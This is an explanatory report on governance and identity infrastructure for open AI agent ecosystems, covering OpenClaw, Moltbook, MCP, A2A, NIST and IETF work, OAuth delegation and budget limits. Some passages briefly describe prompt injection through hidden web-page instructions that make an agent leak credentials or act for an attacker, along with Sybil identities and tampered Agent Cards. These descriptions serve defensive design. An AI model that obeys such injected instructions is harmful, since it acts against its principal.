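# Governance architectures for internet-scale AI agent ecosystems

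## What is an internet-scale agent ecosystem, and what would it mean to govern one?

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as calling software tools, sending messages or making payments. Unlike a chatbot that only recommends a hotel, an agent can also book the room. An agent ecosystem consists of many agents that are run by different operators and interact through shared protocols, registries or marketplaces. It is internet-scale when agents can find and do business with each other across the open internet without anyone connecting them beforehand.

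When an agent overspends or leaks a document, somebody has to find out who was responsible, stop the agent and repair the damage. Inside a company, management does this. On the open internet, the agent's operator, its owner, the model provider and the service the agent uses may be four parties in four countries, none with authority over the others. Governing an agent ecosystem means having rules and institutions that handle such failures without a common manager. Some proposals call for new institutions, while others would extend existing standards and law. Some people doubt that agents need a single architecture.

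### Agents and the people behind them

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its operator is whoever runs and configures it. A programmer who runs an assistant on a home computer is both, but someone who uses a travel company's agent is only the principal. Both words also have legal meanings. In agency law, a principal is someone for whom another person acts. The EU's AI Act uses "operator" as a collective term for providers, deployers, importers and others, so a company can be an operator under the Act without running any agent.

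Agents differ from older software partly in how they receive instructions, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation. Clicking a "buy" button clearly grants permission and leaves a record. An agent may instead receive a scanned invoice and a voice message, and must work out from these what its principal wants and how far the permission goes, even though people could reasonably disagree about the answer.

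When such an agent contacts a service, the service must verify the agent's identity (authentication) and determine what it may do (authorisation). The agent usually presents a credential, a digitally signed statement that proves its identity, attributes or authority. The signature lets the service check who issued the statement and that nobody has altered it since. Revocation cancels a credential before it expires. Delegation means giving some of one's authority to an agent, which may pass part of it on to another agent. South observes that in practice agents often act under the user's own identity, so the service cannot tell the agent from the user.

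### One company's pipeline and the open internet

Through 2025, most systems with several agents were pipelines inside one organisation. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) describes how developers using toolkits such as CrewAI give each agent a role (researcher, writer, coder), assign its tools and fix the order of the tasks. A central program, called the orchestrator, hands out the work. The company can identify every agent, keep all the logs in one place and switch the whole system off if something goes wrong.

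In an open ecosystem, no single party assigns the work. People and companies deploy agents independently, on their own hardware or rented servers, and the agents find each other through registries and shared protocols. This affects even basic tasks such as checking identity. A company can keep one directory of its staff and software and have every internal system consult it. South judges that today's login standards work well for agents inside such a "trust domain", but may fall short when an agent uses another organisation's systems or works for long stretches without its user.

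Company pipelines and open ecosystems overlap. A company can hire an outside agent for a single step of its pipeline, and an open ecosystem still depends on central parties who run the registry, own the site where agents meet, or supply the models. None of these parties assigns the agents their tasks, but each can refuse service, which makes them obvious points at which to govern the ecosystem.

### Two protocols

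A protocol is an agreed format for messages between machines. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. For example, an airline that wants agents to search its flights can set up an MCP server, a program that lists functions and describes what each does and what inputs it needs. The agent's software connects to the server, the model picks a function and fills in the dates, and the server runs the search and returns the result. The airline builds the server once, and any agent that uses MCP can use it. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites the popular comparison of MCP with USB-C, the plug that fits many devices. The first design of MCP had no authentication. South reports that its developers added it later and settled on OAuth 2.1, a framework that lets a user give one application access to their account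 at another without sharing the password.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 with more than 50 partners, connects agents to other agents. An operator publishes an Agent Card, a small file hosted at a standard web address, which lists who provides the agent, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. Another agent reads the card and sends a request for work to the listed address. Unlike an MCP tool, which runs a defined function, the agent receiving the request interprets it, has its own operator, and may delegate part of the work to other agents.

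An Agent Card describes how to reach an agent once others have found it, but finding a suitable agent is harder. The internet's domain name system turns an exact name into an address, whereas searching for an agent, as Du and colleagues point out, is more like a web search. Candidates have to be ranked against a loosely worded need, and two weather agents may return contradictory forecasts. Whoever ranks the agents will have considerable influence over which ones get work.

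### OpenClaw and Moltbook

The most closely studied open ecosystem grew up around OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published, under another name, in November 2025. It runs on user-controlled hardware, takes instructions through a messaging app and draws on a language model of the user's choice. Users extend it with skills, which are folders containing a text file of instructions that the agent follows to do a task, including which tools to call. By Ruan's count, people had published more than 10,700 skills on ClawHub, the community's registry, by spring 2026. Anyone could publish a skill without permission, and attackers took advantage of that.

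Moltbook is a Reddit-style discussion site meant only for agents. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and Meta bought it in March. Schlicht says he wrote none of the code and had an AI assistant build the site. The home page, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, listed three steps for joining. The owner sends the agent a link to an instruction file, the agent signs up and sends back a claim link, and the owner confirms ownership in a public post on X. This procedure ties the agent to a social media account rather than to a legal person. It also did not verify that an agent was writing the posts, and within days a journalist had posted there by hand.

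People seem to have shaped much of what made Moltbook famous. OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals to look for something to do, and prompting one by hand disrupts that timing. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used these disruptions to distinguish human-prompted posts from autonomous ones, and concluded that humans overwhelmingly drove the viral stories of agents founding religions and declaring hostility towards humanity. Li had to infer human involvement from the timing of posts, which for governance is a poor substitute for a record of who instructed whom.

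The size of the network depends on whether one counts registered agents, active agents or the people behind them. Ruan gives more than 770,000 registered agents, of which about 90,700, or 12 percent, were active. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, give the same active figure, 90,704, for the three weeks from 28 January to 20 February. But registrations passed 1.5 million within weeks of the launch, according to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), and the active share of that total is about 6 percent. One owner could also register many agents. In February the security firm Wiz found some 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million.

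Both numbers have risen since. In early June 2026 the site's counter showed about 2.9 million registered agents, of which human owners had verified about 207,000. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments made by 181,585 agents between 27 January and 15 June. The archive in *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) holds 179,062 agents up to 6 May, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* has about 185,000. If these collections are comparable, the number of agents that had ever taken part roughly doubled after February and then seems to have levelled off. Only 30,076 agents, about one in a hundred of those registered, passed Lai and colleagues' test of regular activity, which required an account at least 15 days old and ten or more regularly spaced posts or comments, with at most one gap longer than a week.

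The active agents also did little together. Yee and Koh place 93.5 percent of the 90,704 active agents in a periphery with little activity. Among 60,045 technical discussions, they found 164 that met their criteria for collaboration, which included at least three agents, five comments and half an hour's duration. On an automated score that rewarded working code and tests, 6.7 percent of these succeeded, and as a group they did worse than comparable threads with a single agent. Yee and Koh acknowledge that the agents may have collaborated on harder problems, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of cooperation. Still, Moltbook is much stronger evidence that strangers' agents can gather in large numbers without anyone's permission than that they can already collaborate successfully. The archive does not record which model each agent ran on, so an outsider could not use it to trace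 a pattern of bad behaviour to one model.

OpenClaw remains under active development. Version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, changed its setup, skills, security and collaboration features (InfoQ, *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents*, 2026), and another release followed in October (OpenClaw, *v2026.10.1*, 2026). A foundation now looks after the project, and the software company Red Hat is one of its sponsors (Watt, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*, 2026). Businesses have been slower to adopt it. In *OpenClaw Enterprise* (2026), a post on the project's blog, Lin writes that the deployment of persistent agents remains limited, that most IT departments ban such platforms by default, and that organisations first want a stronger common standard for security, safety and governance. Lin was announcing a product meant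 to meet that demand, which is a reason to discount the account a little, although software projects rarely understate their own adoption.

### A trip to Brazil

An invented case involving money is a harder test than forum posts. A traveller in Germany asks an agent to arrange a trip to Brazil for at most 1,000 euros. A start-up in Singapore runs the agent on a US company's model. The agent hires two more agents, one for transport and one for the room, and both deal with a booking service in Brazil. The traveller is the principal, and the start-up is the first agent's operator. The two hired agents have their own operators, whom the traveller has never heard of.

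Now suppose one hired agent commits 600 euros and the other 700. Each has stayed under 1,000, but together they have overspent by 300. This happened because the first agent passed on the limit without dividing it, and nobody had to lie or break into anything. South calls the general problem recursive delegation, in which agents hand tasks to other agents and no clear mechanism narrows the authority at each step.

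Three kinds of building block are available for dealing with such cases:

- Technical standards are shared specifications with which machines under different owners can check an agent's identity and authority and keep comparable records of what it did.
- Risk taxonomies are organised lists of the ways agents can fail or do harm, which operators use to choose their controls.
- Charters are documents that state the values or duties an ecosystem is meant to serve, from a treaty to a foundation's founding rules.

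### Eight functions

Judging whether these suffice requires an account of what governance has to do. The criteria below are this report's own, and no standards body or legislature has adopted them. Others might reasonably divide the work of governance differently.

| Function | What it would mean for the trip |
|---|---|
| Attribute an act | Establish which agent placed each order, who runs it and for whom it acted |
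| Limit it | Block the second order, because the total would pass 1,000 euros |
| Record it | Keep an audit trail from which someone other than the operators can reconstruct the bookings |
| Make rules | Decide, for example, whether a hired agent may hire another |
| Enforce them | Fine, suspend or shut out an operator that breaks the rules |
| Settle disputes | Rule on who owes the extra 300 euros |
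| Compensate harm | Get the money to whoever should not have borne the loss |
| Answer to those affected | Give travellers, and people who never chose to deal with an agent, a way to challenge how the system works |

The functions also have to connect. Suppose an auditor discovers that the agent for the room routinely ignores spending limits. That finding protects the next traveller only if it reaches someone who can revoke the agent's credential, and only if booking services check for revocations before they accept an order. Otherwise the agent can keep taking bookings even though the ecosystem has both audit and enforcement functions. Ruan similarly argues that existing AI governance frameworks supply necessary parts but no means of coordinating them.

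Governance can be connected without a single body at the top. A card company that already reverses disputed charges might handle the refund, and an ordinary court might settle the disagreement over the 300 euros. This would work as long as each can get the records the other parties hold and tell from them which operator to pursue.

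## How can a service know which agent it is dealing with?

Before a hired agent accepts a job from the Singapore start-up's agent, the hired agent's operator may want to know who is asking. That could mean the model, the software built around the model, the running copy, the company that runs it, or the traveller. Each can change while the others stay the same. For example, the start-up could switch to another company's model and keep its product's name. It may also run thousands of copies at once, each for a different customer.

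| Meaning of "agent identity" | In the trip to Brazil | Why a service might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The US company's language model | To trace a fault that many agents share |
| Software | The start-up's travel assistant, in a particular version | To recognise a product with a known defect |
| Instance | The copy working on this traveller's booking | To stop one faulty copy and leave the rest running |
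| Operator | The start-up | To send a complaint, a bill or a summons |
| Principal | The traveller | To learn whose instructions and money are behind the order |

Standards writers have not fully settled what an agent's identifier should refer to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a recent discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. OAuth gives each application a client identifier, but its users have not always been precise about whether that identifier names a program or one running copy of it. If an agent starts a subagent to do part of a task and both use the program's identifier, a service cannot block the subagent without also blocking the agent that created it.

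The model is probably the hardest of the five to verify. Operators usually access a model on another company's servers, so a credential that names the model tends to rely on the operator's own claim.

### Keys and credentials

Nearly all the methods below use public-key cryptography. The agent's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives out. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes a check against the public key. By itself, this shows only that different signatures came from the same key holder. To attach a name to the key, somebody has to sign a statement that the key belongs to a certain program, company or web address. The methods differ mainly in who signs that statement and what they check first.

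Many agents have no reliable way to identify themselves. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Fisher and Galluzzo for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people giving agents their own passwords, which makes the agents indistinguishable from their users. Developers often give an agent an API key, a long code that a program sends with every request. Anyone who copies the code can use it, and people leave such codes in configuration files and logs. An agent that runs on its owner's computer under the owner's account, as OpenClaw agents can, also appears to be its owner.

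### Identity from the company's own servers

In cloud computing, a workload is a program running on an organisation's machines. Large companies run many thousands of them, and these have to authenticate to each other without a person typing in a password. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a widely used open standard for this. An agent can get its identity in the same way:

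1. The company starts the agent on one of its servers.
2. A provisioning program gathers evidence about what has started, such as which machine it is on, how it was configured and whether the software matches an approved version.
3. If the evidence satisfies the company's policy, the program issues a credential that ties a new public key to a name within the company's trust domain.
4. The agent presents this credential to a service and proves that it holds the matching private key.
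5. The credential soon expires, and the provisioning program checks the agent again before it issues another.

Step 4 usually happens while the two machines set up an encrypted connection and exchange certificates. This fails when a proxy or load balancer sits between them, because the proxy ends one connection and opens another, so the service receives the proxy's certificate rather than the agent's. The agent can instead sign each message, and the signature stays valid after the message passes through the proxy. Someone who intercepts a signed message may be able to send it again, so designers give each message a short lifetime and a number that works only once.

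An IETF group called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is extending this approach to programs that work across several systems. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents in a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). The model sets out the functions needed, from identifiers to monitoring, which one product or several could supply. Each agent gets exactly one WIMSE identifier. Its credentials are short-lived, so a stolen one soon stops working and there is less need to revoke it. The language model must never have access to the credentials, because an attacker could hide instructions in a web page that get the model to disclose them.

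With workload identity, a company vouches that a program it started, under conditions it checked, holds a certain key. An outsider who receives the credential must still decide whether to believe the company. The program's name is also unique only within the company's trust domain.

SPIFFE is mature, but much of the WIMSE work is still in draft. The WIMSE group has adopted AIMS, and by September 2026 a group draft had replaced the original individual draft. Adoption means the group will work on the text, which may still change a good deal before it becomes a standard.

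*Assembly Required*, the AIMS team's account published by IDPro, an association of identity professionals, argues that most of what agents need already exists and that every new proposal the team saw was reinventing token formats and credential lifecycles. It calls the problem an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap. A commenter from Hushmesh, which is working on a rival design, objected under NIST's post that when agents from several organisations work together, each service ends up trusting the servers, staff and key management of all those organisations, and that these dependencies increase with every agent added. The commenter has an interest in saying so, but the argument is sound for open ecosystems. It is much weaker inside one company, which has to trust its own servers anyway.

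### Signed requests to websites

The booking service in Brazil may never have dealt with the operators of the hired agents. Web Bot Auth, another IETF effort, is meant for such cases. Websites now recognise automated visitors mostly by a text label that anyone can copy, or by network address. On a rented server, the address belongs to the cloud company, and its reputation may come from an earlier tenant's activity.

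Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google (2026) propose in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that operators sign their agents' requests. The operator publishes its public keys at an address on its own web domain. Each request carries that address, a signature, and a line stating what the signature covers and when it expires. The website fetches the keys, checks the signature, and stores the keys for next time. It records what it learns about the agent under the address rather than the key, so the operator can replace its keys without losing the agent's history.

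A valid signature proves that someone holding one of the keys at that address signed the covered part of the message. The signer must cover at least the name of the destination site. If the signature covers nothing more, anyone who copies it can reuse it for other pages on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Signers can also cover the page and the type of request, but the body of the message stays unprotected unless the agent signs a digest of it. This would matter for the trip, since an order for 600 euros would normally go in the body.

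With Web Bot Auth, whoever controls a web domain vouches for the keys published there, and no third party vouches for the domain. The website learns which service sent a request, but not which instance sent it or for which customer. Web Bot Auth became a working-group draft only in September 2026, although operators already use earlier versions, and the new draft accommodates the old format. A companion IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a file in which operators provide information about their agents. This file is separate from the Agent Card used in A2A.

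Web Bot Auth can also authenticate the crawlers that read publishers' statements about how AI systems may use their pages. AIPREF, a neighbouring IETF group, is developing a way to make those statements but, as Flanagan (2026) notes in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, does not try to authenticate the crawlers.

### Signed Agent Cards

An agent may get another agent's A2A Agent Card from a registry rather than from the operator who wrote it. A dishonest registry could change the address on the card and divert work meant for that agent. The A2A specification therefore lets operators sign their cards. The recipient looks up the operator's public key and uses it to check that nobody has altered the card since it was signed.

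An operator that signs its agent's card in A2A vouches for its own description of the agent. The signature cannot show that the agent is good at booking rooms, and it helps only if the recipient can reliably find out whose key it is. It also does not authenticate the agent that eventually answers, because anyone can copy a signed card and show it to others. A2A uses an established signature format but makes signing optional, so a recipient cannot treat an unsigned card as a sign of fraud.

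### Decentralised identifiers and company credentials

Workload identity takes names from a company's own system, and Web Bot Auth ties them to a web domain. A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its holder creates, and it need not depend on either. It leads to a small document containing the holder's public keys. Some kinds of DID are derived directly from a key, so a program can create one in a fraction of a second without asking anybody.

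For that reason, a service can learn little about a DID's holder without a verifiable credential, which is a signed statement in a standard format. For example, a travel association might sign a statement that the agent with a certain DID belongs to one of its members. The agent presents the statement to the booking service and signs a fresh random number to prove that it controls the DID. The service checks both signatures and then has to decide whether to trust the association.

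The World Wide Web Consortium has finished the basic standards for both, but people running agents have not agreed on which issuers to accept or what the credentials should contain. NIST left DIDs off the list of standards it was considering for agents, and *Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper* (Astral, 2026) asked NIST to include them. Companies are also building their own frameworks. Cisco announced a first release of AGNTCY Agent Identity, which assigns, verifies and manages agents' credentials. Cisco gives the example of a loan application in which one agent collects the customer's documents and others fetch a credit history and check employment records.

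A service that wants to be able to sue someone over an agent's actions needs to link the agent to a legal person. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a worldwide system of Legal Entity Identifiers (LEIs), 20-character codes for companies and other organisations that are used mainly in finance. It now also has a digital version, the verifiable LEI. GLEIF accredits issuers, which check a company and sign a credential for it. The company can then sign credentials for people who act in its name. If companies also signed credentials for their agents, a service that had never dealt with an agent could trace it to a registered organisation.

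The issuer would vouch that the company exists and that the credential belongs to it, and the company would vouch for the agent. Company codes are well established, but using them for agents is new. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF and the FIDO Alliance, which develops replacements for passwords, among several organisations now building ways to verify agents. FIDO is looking at how to tie an agent's credential to its user, which would help with private individuals, who generally have no company code. NIST describes FIDO's work as still at an early stage.

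### NIST's attempt to bring order

In the United States, NIST has taken on much of the work of combining these methods. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative, part of which supports research on agent security and identity, according to the blog post *Who Is That Agent?*. The centre also scheduled listening sessions for April 2026 on barriers to AI in healthcare, finance and education.

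A different part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, builds working demonstrations out of commercial products. In February 2026 it asked for views on a possible project about agents. The concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists SPIFFE, OAuth and MCP among the standards under consideration. It includes several basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should include, whether the identity should last for one task or stay fixed, and how an organisation should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys.

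*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk in November, reports more than 600 formal responses. In reply to a separate NIST request about agent security, the OpenID Foundation warned that people expect detailed answers from an identity infrastructure that is "still maturing in its use and deployment".

The August post drew on the public comments. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. They consider SPIFFE and OAuth a good start for companies. Consumers' agents are harder because the service has little or no control over how they identify themselves. They expect people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure alternative is also easy. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. *Design Tenets for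 Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series, followed in October. NIST had announced it as a discussion of principles for durable designs.

The demonstration was still being planned in November, and its first phase will leave out the encounters that matter most in an open ecosystem. Booth and colleagues restrict that phase to companies' own use of agents, where the company can see and control more, and defer "external agents from untrusted sources" to a possible later phase. This order is sensible for a laboratory with limited staff, but the booking service in Brazil can expect little help from the project for now. Even within a company, the handling of long chains of agents is unsettled. WorkOS, which sells login software, tells developers whose designs depend on such chains to "expect to pioneer".

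### One operator, many identities

Suppose the booking service blocks an agent that keeps placing orders it cannot pay for. The agent's operator can bring it back an hour later under a new name. The operator can also run a hundred names at once and have them recommend each other, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, where registering cost almost nothing, owners had about 88 agents each on average. Many of these owners may have had no bad intentions, but the ratio suggests how freely people create identities when they can.

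How well a method stops an agent from switching identities depends on how easy it is to get a new one. A DID can be free. A company can issue itself any number of workload identities, though a service could treat the whole trust domain as one party. Under Web Bot Auth, the operator needs a new web address for each new identity, but domains are cheap. Meunier and Major acknowledge that nothing stops an agent from abandoning one address for another, and they do not try to prevent it. Their protocol is for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

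Company credentials cost more because someone has to register a company and an issuer has to check it. A fraudster can still set up shell companies, but probably can't create many of them quickly. However, requiring these credentials shuts out people without a company, such as a hobbyist who runs an OpenClaw agent at home.

Services can also accept identities that are easy to create but trust them less. A new agent might have to pay in advance, or face a low spending limit until it has completed some orders. This removes most of the benefit of switching to a new identity, but also burdens every honest newcomer. It also works slowly, because Web Bot Auth gives websites no way to share assessments of agents, so site operators each have to learn from their own losses. Sharing assessments would require someone to collect them and hear complaints, which raises the question of who should run registries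 and act as trust anchor.

### A valid identity and bad conduct

Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the web's new identity layer lets a service identify an agent but does not settle whether to admit it. Meunier and Major acknowledge the same limit in their own protocol, where a valid signature does not show that the agent is harmless, or even that it has permission for what it requests.

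Proof of identity does not guarantee good intentions in people or agents, but a person's aims usually stay the same for the rest of the day. An agent may read a web page that contains hidden instructions and start working for whoever wrote them, even though its key, operator and software are unchanged. Checks made when the credential was issued would not reveal this change. The AIMS rule that keeps credentials away from the language model prevents the attacker from stealing the key, but the attacker may not need it, since the agent will sign the harmful request itself.

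Perfect credentials would not have prevented the overspending on the trip either. The booking service lacked evidence of how much each agent was allowed to spend, which is a matter of delegation. Identity would help afterwards, because if the service can show which agent placed the second order and which company ran it, it at least knows whom to ask for the money and can refuse that company's agents next time.

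### The privacy objection

Identifying agents may expose the people who use them. Flanagan imagines someone who uses an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, or someone who is looking for new work without telling their current clients. Websites already track visitors, but an agent's requests can reveal more than a browsing history. Visiting several airlines' sites shows that a person is interested in flying, while their agent might disclose that they need a flight suited to a medical condition, below a certain price, in time for a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. If the agent uses the same identifier everywhere, services can compare records and combine these details.

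Flanagan does not conclude that agents should be anonymous. A service can recognise software as an agent without learning who its user is, and an agent can prove that it is authorised to take an action without naming the person who authorised it. However, the extra information agents exchange to earn trust may identify the user anyway.

Selective disclosure is a technical response to this worry. An issuer, such as the traveller's bank, combines each fact it can confirm (name, date of birth, country, ability to pay) with a random number to compute a short code that nobody can turn back into the fact. The bank signs the list of codes. To show that the traveller can pay, the agent sends the signed list, that one fact and its random number. The booking service recomputes the code and checks that it is on the list. The service then knows that the bank has confirmed the traveller's ability to pay,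 and it learns nothing about the other facts.

This hides the facts, but services may still be able to link visits. The signed list is the same each time, so two services that receive it can tell they have dealt with the same person. The bank can prevent this by issuing a batch of single-use credentials, or by using newer signature schemes that let the agent produce a different-looking proof for every service. Neither method helps if the agent reveals who the traveller is, and a hotel will eventually need the guest's name. But an airline doesn't need a name to answer a question about prices, and most of what an agent does is closer to that.

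This kind of privacy seems to conflict with preventing one owner from using many identities, because a service that cannot link two visits also cannot tell whether two agents have the same owner. A partial solution is to give each person one pseudonym per service. The booking service could then recognise a returning customer and refuse a second account, but it could not match its pseudonyms with the airline's. The bank or other credential issuer might still be able to connect a pseudonym to a name. If a customer didn't pay for an order, the booking service would want that name, and someone would have to decide whether to disclose it.

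## How can an agent prove that it was allowed to act?

The booking service in Brazil can learn from a valid signature which company's agent sent a 600-euro order, but it also needs evidence that the traveller allowed the agent to spend the money. On today's web, such evidence usually comes from OAuth, the framework that MCP's developers chose. OAuth works well when one person gives one application access to one account, but less well when agents hire other agents.

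### Consent, token, scope and expiry

Suppose the start-up's agent needs the traveller's online calendar to find free dates. If the traveller hands over the calendar password, the agent can also delete appointments, and the traveller can stop it only by changing the password. OAuth replaces the password with a limited pass:

1. The start-up's software sends the traveller's browser to the calendar company's authorisation server, the program that decides who gets access, and asks for permission to read the calendar.
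2. The traveller logs in there and approves the request on a consent screen.
3. The authorisation server issues an access token, a string of characters that stands for the permission, to the start-up's software.
4. The agent sends the token with every request to the calendar.
5. The calendar service checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the request.

The token's scope is the list of things it permits, such as reading the calendar but not changing it. Each service defines its own scopes, usually as short labels with no place for a purpose or an amount of money. A short expiry time limits the harm if a token is stolen. Flanagan (2026) compares many access tokens to cash in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, because whoever holds one can use it. A safer design ties the token to a private key, so a thief would need the key too. The IETF's OAuth group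 held several meetings in September 2026 to reconsider assumptions like these, partly because software agents now act with less human involvement.

The token is good evidence of permission for a narrow request like this one, because someone logged in as the traveller and approved that exact request. It is weaker evidence for a broader task such as arranging a trip, because the traveller approves only a general description before the agent has worked out what it will do.

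### A token that names two parties

Suppose the traveller also has an account with the booking service and has let the start-up's agent use it. If that agent gives its token to the transport agent it hired, the booking service may not be able to tell the two agents apart. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, provides a way to trade one token for another and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the new token identifies only the traveller, and the service treats the agent as the traveller. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both the agent and the traveller.

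To get a delegated token, the transport agent sends the authorisation server the token it received with the job and a second token that represents itself. It also states which service it wants to use and for what. The server verifies both tokens and applies its own policy. The first token may include a "may act" field, which lists who may act for the traveller. The new token could then contain the following:

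| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | The traveller |
| Current actor | The transport agent |
| Earlier actor | The start-up's agent |
| Audience | The booking service |
| Scope | Book transport |
| Expiry | 30 minutes after issue |

The booking service can now treat the agent differently from the traveller, for example by letting it book seats but not close the account. All the parties rely on one authorisation server, which records the consent and issues tokens that the service accepts. This is why engineers understand a single step of delegation well.

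### Chains across organisations

The transport agent may in turn hire another operator's agent to book the bus from the airport. Token exchange can record this chain by nesting each earlier actor inside the entry for the next. But the standard by Jones and colleagues treats earlier actors as "informational only" and requires services to ignore them when deciding on access. A booking service that distrusts one of the earlier agents therefore cannot refuse the order for that reason under the standard.

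The record also depends on every authorisation server copying the earlier entries faithfully. When the servers belong to different organisations, one of them could leave an agent out, and the booking service would have no standard way to notice. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that token exchange lacks common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the path. It proposes six alternative profiles, three of which disclose, respectively, the whole path, part of it, and only the actor. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that the kinds of token used between organisations also lack a consistent way to represent the actor.

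Designers disagree about whether services should see the chain. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) would let every service inspect it, so that a service could refuse a certain user's request when it comes through a certain pair of agents. Hardt (2026) removed the chain from the tokens in an earlier version of *AAuth Protocol* because it "served no reader". Hardt argues that the immediate caller already signs its own request, and that the service has no relationship with the parties further up the chain and cannot evaluate them. Naming those parties would also reveal which tools the traveller uses. In Hardt's design, a server that the traveller chooses keeps the chain instead.

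Hardt's argument is convincing for ordinary bookings, because a hotel has little use for the name of an unfamiliar agent two steps back. It is less convincing when the hotel would recognise the name, perhaps because that agent caused losses last month. The hotel would then have to rely on the traveller's server to stop the order.

### The narrowing rule

Many designs for delegation include a narrowing rule, which engineers call attenuation: each agent may pass on only a subset of its own authority. If A₀ is the set of actions that the traveller permits the first agent, A₁ the set that this agent passes on, and so on, the rule requires

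Aₙ ⊆ … ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀.

The last agent in the chain can do only what the traveller permitted the first one to do, however long the chain is. A passed-on permission also should not outlast the original. Limits on hiring further agents carry down the chain too, as in King and colleagues' example of an agent that may delegate "at most one level further".

In token exchange, the authorisation server may issue a token with less scope or one of an entirely different kind, but it is not required to narrow the scope. *DAAP* (Kumar, 2026), a draft from August, includes narrowed delegation in a fuller set of rules for agents.

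Hardt rejects a formal subset rule for chains of services. When a flight-booking service calls a payment processor, for example, the processor has to charge a card. A strict subset rule would block the purchase because neither the traveller nor the agent could charge the card directly. Hardt would instead have the traveller's server judge each step separately.

The example shows that a simple comparison of scopes can fail, but it is weaker evidence against the rule itself. The booking service can charge cards because of its own contract with the processor, and the traveller never had that power to pass on. The traveller granted permission to spend a certain sum on a flight, and this permission can still narrow at every step. It is hard to write tokens that keep the two sources of authority separate, and a list of short labels cannot do it.

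### Two limits of 1,000 euros

Even a perfectly enforced narrowing rule would not have prevented the overspending on the trip. When the first agent gives both hired agents the full 1,000-euro limit, it follows the rule because neither limit exceeds the original, but together the two can spend 2,000 euros. If three hired agents each hired three more and copied the limit every time, the last nine could together spend 9,000 euros.

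This happens because the rule compares each permission only with the one it came from, not with others derived from the same source. That check is enough for permission to read a calendar, which any number of agents can share without using it up. But a budget runs out, so giving each agent a copy lets them together spend more than the traveller authorised.

| How the first agent passes on the limit | Most the two agents can spend | Orders for 600 and 700 euros |
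|---|---|---|
| Copies it to both | 2,000 euros | Both go through |
| Splits it, 500 euros each | 1,000 euros | Services refuse both |
| Has both draw on a shared running total | 1,000 euros | The first goes through, and 400 euros remain |

Splitting the budget is simple because the hired agents don't need to know about each other, but the first agent has to guess the prices in advance. A flight for 550 euros and a room for 400 would fit the traveller's budget, but an even split would block the flight because each agent could spend only 500. The first agent could move 50 euros to the transport agent, but only after reliably reducing the room agent's limit. Even with a split, someone has to add up the transport agent's orders if it buys from two services, or it could spend 500 euros at each.

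A shared running total avoids the guesswork. Before accepting an order, a service asks whoever keeps the total to reserve the amount. The check and the deduction must happen in a single step, since otherwise both agents could find the same 1,000 euros available and both go ahead. Cancelled orders must release their reservations. Every service must be able to reach the total, so an outage stops all purchases. Whoever keeps the total also learns what the traveller buys and when.

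For money, the shared total is usually the better choice, because card issuers already keep one. If both hired agents paid with the same virtual card, limited to 1,000 euros, the issuer would decline the second order without knowing anything about agents. But it might not notice if one of them bought gift cards instead of a flight, and it cannot enforce other limits, such as how many messages an agent may send in the traveller's name. Delegation standards do little to help here. Kumar's draft explicitly leaves payments and budget ledgers to other specifications, so agents could follow its narrowing rules and still overspend.

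### Withdrawing consent

Now the traveller cancels the trip and withdraws consent. Services often check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it, so the token keeps working until it expires. If it lasts 30 minutes and an agent makes 20 calls a minute, the agent can make up to 30 × 20 = 600 calls after the withdrawal. The maximum occurs when the traveller withdraws consent just after the server issues the token. If the withdrawal comes at a random moment in the token's life, the average is 300 calls.

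The service can prevent nearly all of these calls by checking the token's status with the authorisation server every time. The server then has to answer 20 extra queries a minute for this agent alone, and the service needs a rule for what to do when it gets no answer. King and colleagues suggest refusing the agent's request when the stakes are high, and accepting and logging it when they are low.

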